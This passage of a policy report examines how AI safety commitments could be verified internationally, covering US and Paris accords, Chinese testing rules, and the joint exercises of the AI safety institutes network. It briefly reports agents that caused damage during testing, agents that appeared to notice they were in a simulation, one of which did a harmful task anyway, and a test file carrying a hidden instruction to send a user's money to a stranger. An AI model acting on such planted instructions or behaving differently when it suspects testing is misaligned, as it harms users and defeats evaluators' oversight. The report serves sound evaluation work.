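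On December 3, the companies agreed on deadlines for hiring an auditor (the end of the year) and for having minimum standards for their controls (January 31, 2027). They also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by January 31, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

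The accord is a weak form of verification because the company chooses the auditor and there are no stated penalties. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders, according to The News International. Even that change would give China no way to verify anything. The accord's main value for a future agreement is that a company that has organized its records for one outsider could open them to another more quickly.

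The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France launched on November 9, is international but looser. Developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format.

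Counts of the signatories differ because the list stayed open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments, but omits Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian text does not.

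The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, which sets no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Of the five developers with the most compute, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Google did sign ten British-brokered principles for responsible development in December, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

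An executive order of June 2026 told American officials to design a voluntary framework by August 1 for testing AI models before release. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the order includes protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.

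This comes closer to the example rule than the accord or the Paris Call, because a government gets the model before release. But the threshold depends on a classified assessment of hacking skills, so China could neither judge nor accept the methods. The framework is also secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, even willing American companies could not take part in a joint evaluation.

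Chinese developers already have binding duties, though for different dangers. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the regulator before a company offers the public a service that could sway opinion. Under technical requirements from 2024, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Most of the listed risks concern illegal or politically unwelcome content. A government framework from September 2025 also covers weapons and loss of control, but only as guidance. The 2023 rules don't apply to models a company never offers to the public in China.

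China has experience with compulsory testing of AI models before release, and the United States has experience with more thorough tests for dangerous abilities, but neither country lets the other's experts see its results.

### Whether a state's signature is enough

A treaty binds the state that signs it, which must then require its developers to comply. In the United States, that would take a law, or at least a firm legal basis for ordering companies to submit their models. Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball. Under its own terms, the June order cannot be read as authority for compulsory licensing, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes.

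US courts could be another obstacle, because a company that objected to a joint evaluation could sue, and a judge could suspend the US side of the agreement. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as protected speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech safeguards in case they do.

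The American government can still put a lot of pressure on AI developers without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for over two weeks. Conner calls the current arrangement a de facto licensing system. But an administration can drop such pressure as easily as apply it, so China would have good reason to ask for a statute.

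The Chinese government could give its companies orders more easily, but outsiders would find it harder to learn what those orders were. A public law requiring Chinese developers to admit joint testers would help, but it would be better evidence if the models arrived at the facility and chip records showed that none was missing.

No army will let a rival test a model that it uses for planning or cyberattacks. For models trained at military sites, the agreement's members could only count the chips that go in. But armies may prefer to adapt a company's model, and testers could examine that model before the company handed it over. They would not see what the army added afterward, and a modest amount of extra training can add a lot of capability.

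**Internal models.** A developer might use its best model for its own research and never release it. The example rule forbids deployment without a pass, so a company could argue that internal use doesn't count as deployment. The American framework has a similar gap, since its 30-day period ends with a release to partners, which may never happen. OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing, so the agreement should treat any use outside a secure test as deployment. Inspectors would then need the company's internal logs, because they would have no public service to compare with the tested model.

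**Open weights.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other testers can run the model at full depth without asking permission. This is the only case in which they need little from the developer beyond its training records. But by then the developer has lost control of the model, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and anyone can remove the safeguards, a risk the Paris Call acknowledges. A model meant for publication should therefore have to pass testing without its safeguards, and after the testers have trained it further on dangerous tasks.

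Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their leading models, while the top American companies mostly keep theirs private. American testers can therefore already examine much of China's best work in depth, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with the best American models. Beijing could fairly ask for access to those American models before submitting its own unreleased ones.

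## The network of AI safety institutes as shared testing capacity

A joint evaluation needs testers whom several governments accept. The closest thing to a pool of such testers is the network of AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models. The network has ten members, not including China, and has published three joint exercises. These exercises are the best public evidence of how closely national testers agree when they test the same model.

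### Members and purpose

Governments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 agreed to link their institutes, and the Network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership was unchanged when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

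In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became the coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The new name leaves out the word "safety", a change MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names, becoming the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

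The Network's members exchange methods and run tests together, but they do not inspect anyone, and each still works for its own government. CAISI (2026) said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions, as well as for good measurement. That is normal for a national agency, but it would not reassure the Chinese government.

### Same model, different scores

The first exercise, in October and November 2024, matters most for a treaty because the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same tests and compared scores. The model was Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta has published. One test consisted of grade-school math problems, and another of questions about short texts that did not always contain the answer.

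On the math problems, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported scores of 96.4% from the American team, 94.8% from the British and, at first, 89.9% from the Singaporean. The model seemed to make nearly three times as many mistakes in Singapore's test as in the American one. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and the teams had given the model different amounts of room to reason. After they fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

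The reading scores differed more, though no bug caused the difference. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones.

| Team | Instructions | Reading score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four worked examples | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 |

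These scores are all correct, but they measure what the model does with different amounts of help. If a treaty failed any model that scored above 80 on a test of dangerous skills, a spread like this one would mean that the Americans failed the model while the British and Singaporeans passed it. The published margins of error, 0.4 points or less, did not reveal this problem because they covered only chance variation within each team's set-up.

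These teams were friendly and met every week, but a government that wanted its own company's model to pass could choose the less demanding instructions and defend them as reasonable. Testers in a joint evaluation therefore have to agree on the instructions, the scoring program and the limits on the model's reasoning, as well as the tasks and pass marks.

### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

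The second exercise, whose results were published at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore and Japan led the main part. Singapore ran two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. An AI judge marked every answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and speakers of each language then marked the answers again.

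*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human markers accepted on average 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In Japanese, the disagreement was larger than the average gap between the two models. Disagreements arose most often because the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

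Some disputes came from differences in national law. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was supposed to request a copyright violation involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the model had no violation to refuse. A pass mark based on what is illegal would mean something different in each country. This should be less of a problem in tests for help with biological weapons, since nearly every state has banned them.

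Britain led a smaller part on hacking. It ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean, and on 13,000 prompts from a test that France developed, with ten attempts at each. This time the members agreed on common instructions and software before they started. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with faster reviews and less work reconciling results.

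### Agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, meaning AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the half on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

In Singapore's half, two models each received 156 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as applying for an identity number under a false name. Others were innocent requests that contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. The scores overstate how dangerous the models were, because a model also failed if it refused an innocent request or, on some tasks, if it could not work the tools. With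 only 156 tasks, chance alone could also move a score of 46% by about 8 points either way, assuming the tasks were a random sample.

Two AI judges disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. The human markers did not always agree with each other, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. In at least seven of the English cases, an agent seemed to realize that it was in a simulation. One carried out the harmful task while warning that nobody should do it in reality.

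In the hacking half of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025) ran two models on 119 tasks, ten times each. They began with identical settings and then changed one at a time. Most changes, including different instructions, had little effect. The exception was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from the lowest to the highest setting cut one model's average score on the easier set of tasks by 39%, but had little effect on the other model's.

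Two details are more worrying for anyone setting a pass mark. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so a single attempt would have been a poor measure of its abilities. The test software was also faulty. One task referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four of the ten attempts at it to fail. A search for error messages found signs of technical trouble in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. More capable models could probably have worked around these faults. But a broken test can produce the same low score as a weak model, so under the example rule it could let a dangerous model pass.

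### What the members have agreed on since

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members listed after their San Diego meeting. They agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state their purpose before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for faults and report how uncertain the results are. The members did not settle how much evaluators should publish when their methods could help someone bring out a dangerous ability in a model.

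They completed their first guidance document in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem that the reading test exposed. It recommends that evaluators score all models the same way, but lets them vary the instructions when measuring the most each model can do, since instructions that suit one model may hide another's ability. Evaluators should record each change and its effect, and check AI judges against human marks on a representative sample.

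The guidance covers only tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, how to build new tests, and how to interpret results. The example rule needs nearly all of these. Testers would have to study whether a model could help a terrorist make a virus, and interpret the results to choose a pass mark. The members intend to work on agents next, but they have announced no work on pass marks.

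### What shared evaluation would still need

| Requirement | What some members have | What the Network lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary arrangements with developers | A right to test, or to share one member's access with the rest |
| Legal powers | EU law allows the Commission to demand access to general-purpose models | Power over developers elsewhere |
| Secure facilities | National classified sites | A site open to testers from all members |
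| Staff | National teams of very different sizes | An inspectorate or testing team of its own |
| Common pass marks | Shared advice on automated tests | Any agreed score at which a model fails |
| Duty to share results | Joint reports after exercises | An obligation to share what a member finds |

Access to models is less of a problem for pairs of members than for the whole Network. The Network's joint exercises used models that were already public, but in late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. These arrangements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot block a release.

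The two institutes can also work quickly. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented a single set of results from both institutes. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. For the comparison, the institutes had the American models' safeguards switched off, which requires access that ordinary accounts don't provide. They could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

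The assessment shows that testers from two countries can agree on a result within days when they already share methods and trust each other. However, a rival's institutes tested a Chinese model without any Chinese institute taking part or receiving the same access to the American models.

Secure testing sites exist too, but only inside national governments. Since April 2024, the American nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. Such a setting would be well suited to protecting dangerous test questions from theft, but no Chinese tester could enter it, and few testers from other members could.

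Whether an institute publishes its evaluations depends on its government's politics. Asia Society reports that in June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while the government implemented that month's executive order on model testing. CAISI published its Kimi K3 assessment a month later, so the pause either ended or had exceptions. Other members of the network cannot rely on results that a government may withhold whenever it likes.

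### Four institutes compared

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the reports on all three exercises and recorded what each institute did. Their counts for four of the members show how uneven the Network is:

| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises it helped lead | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
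| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Britain and Singapore have done most of the joint work and supplied its main software, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company of that name). The British institute started with far more money than most. The British government put £100 million into its forerunner in 2023, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024.

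CAISI's strength is its access to the developers, but its political position is weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he took over, because he had worked at Anthropic. If its director can be removed that quickly, CAISI may struggle to make commitments to foreign partners.

Kenya's institute contributed expertise that nobody else in the Network had. For the agent exercise, its staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated material into Kiswahili and marked the answers. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring. Kiswahili was one of the three languages in which the AI judges made the most errors. Adan and colleagues found that the institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record of dedicated computing power.

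National income does not fully explain the difference, because the reports do not record Canada, a rich country, running a model either. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may leave out some of the participants' work and cannot show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles. Institutes can also borrow expertise. For the second exercise, Australia drew on a national research agency, a university and three smaller organizations, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

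For verification, it matters whether a member runs the model itself or only marks another member's output. If Singapore runs the model and Kenya marks the transcripts, Kenya has to trust Singapore that they came from the right model under the agreed settings. Eight of the ten members have run models in at least one exercise, so they could in principle repeat a disputed test. Kenya and Canada would first need their own access to the model and enough computing power to run it. A test with a few hundred questions would need very little computing power compared with training the model.

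### China's missing evaluator

The Network has tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without any Chinese institute taking part. Even if its members wanted to invite one, they would have trouble deciding whom to ask.

The most likely candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese experts introduced around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a coalition of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Several of them know how to test models, and the Shanghai laboratory has published tests of leading models for biological and hacking risks. But the association can't order a company to hand over a model, and it is better suited to representing Chinese experts abroad than to certifying a model for release.

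In China, the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army hold the real power. Asia Society finds that none of them is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of the most advanced models. The regulator's compulsory tests are mostly for illegal and politically unwelcome content. In the United States, too, knowledge and authority are split, with CAISI having the knowledge and other agencies the authority. A Chinese tester and an American tester could therefore agree on a result without either being able to keep a model off the market.

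Contacts with China so far have mostly involved diplomats or individual scientists. China signed the declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the use of generalist officials, without any body that could evaluate models. Scientists have made more progress. At a conference in Singapore in April 2025, researchers from China, the United States and other countries agreed on priorities for AI safety research. No Chinese body has taken part in any of the Network's published exercises.

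### Three ways to include China

Admitting China to the Network would be the quickest way to give Chinese testers the methods the other members use. The joint exercises have relied largely on public models and public questions, so there would be little to steal. Chinese institutes could also improve the Mandarin and Cantonese tests immediately.

The main objection is that China would join as one member among eleven, under rules it had no part in writing. If it did, the others might move their sensitive work on hacking and weapons into smaller groups, leaving China inside a less useful Network. The United States would also have to agree, and it has made clear that it sees the Network as a place to promote American interests. The members could avoid some of these problems by inviting a Chinese laboratory to a single trial exercise on language or agent testing, without deciding who should hold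 a permanent seat.

**A Chinese body could pair with an American one.** The two countries have nearly all the developers the example rule is meant to cover, so it matters most that both accept a result. The pair could start with one risk, such as biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Asia Society considers hacking more sensitive because of American complaints about Chinese cyberattacks. It expects any lasting arrangement to combine technical exchanges between expert bodies with political oversight.

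If only the United States and China tested models together, nobody could break a tie, and any quarrel between the two governments could disrupt the testing. CAISI would also be an awkward partner, because it has published assessments of Chinese models that Beijing may regard as political and China has no obvious equivalent. Other countries would have little reason to accept results they could not check.

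One option is **a separate forum**, either under the United Nations or hosted by a country on good terms with both China and the United States. It would not be associated with the Network's history, and it could include states with large data centers that do not belong to the Network, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. China would probably like this option best, and in 2025 it proposed a new world AI organization based in Shanghai. But the Trump administration would probably reject such a body, and American developers would then be slow to show it unreleased models. A new forum might also develop its own testing methods, and the pilot exercise showed how much scores can vary when methods differ.

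For the example rule, a US–Chinese pair looks like the best place to start, provided it uses the Network's published methods and a third country hosts the work. Singapore would be a natural host because it has led all three exercises and its government talks to both sides. Each side would first run the same test separately on a published model and compare scores. If the scores differed by nine points, as the American and British teams' scores did on the reading test, the two sides would learn why before either brought anything secret.

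India has its own AI safety institute, announced in January 2025, which spreads its work among universities and other partners. India also hosted a global AI summit in February 2026 at which the Network planned to meet, but it was still not on the Network's list of members that July. The Network tests in Hindi and Telugu anyway, and both were among the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable. Indian testers could help fix that. For the example rule they would be useful but not indispensable, since none of the five developers with the most compute is based in India. India would also be an imperfect referee between the United States and China, because it has a disputed border with China and signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains with the United States in November 2026.

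### Could verification grow out of the Network?

The institutes already work together, so the Network could do much of the testing work under an agreement. Its members can write common procedures, train testers from countries that have few of their own, and find faults in a test before a government's reputation depends on the result.

The network could not take over the verifier's job as it stands. No member has given it the right to enter a data center, see a developer's records or demand a model. Its experience is with the second of the verifier's four questions, whether a model has the properties the rule requires. Even on that question, it has worked with models that everyone knew about and has never had to establish that a developer handed over the right one.

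The Network's composition is harder to fix than its powers. Apart from Kenya and Singapore, every member is a formal ally of the United States or, in the EU's case, consists largely of such allies. Chinese officials would suspect favoritism if the Network passed an American model and sabotage if it failed a Chinese one. China would need to run the test itself or watch someone it trusts run it, because better statistics would not remove that suspicion.

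The best defense of the Network is that common methods have to come before any mandate. Three friendly institutes could not get matching scores on grade-school math at the first attempt, so an inspectorate without agreed methods would produce disputes from its first day. Methods are also easier to share than authority. Anyone can download Inspect and Moonshot, and Chinese testers can follow the published guidance without joining the Network.

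Nuclear test monitoring offers a precedent for starting the technical work before there is a treaty. In 1976, with no treaty to enforce, governments at the disarmament talks in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to work out how countries could pool their earthquake records to detect secret nuclear explosions. The group ran its first worldwide trial in 1984, and its work became the basis for the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which states signed in 1996. But Soviet and American scientists both belonged to the group from the beginning, so when their governments negotiated the treaty, neither side had to accept a method that the other had invented alone.
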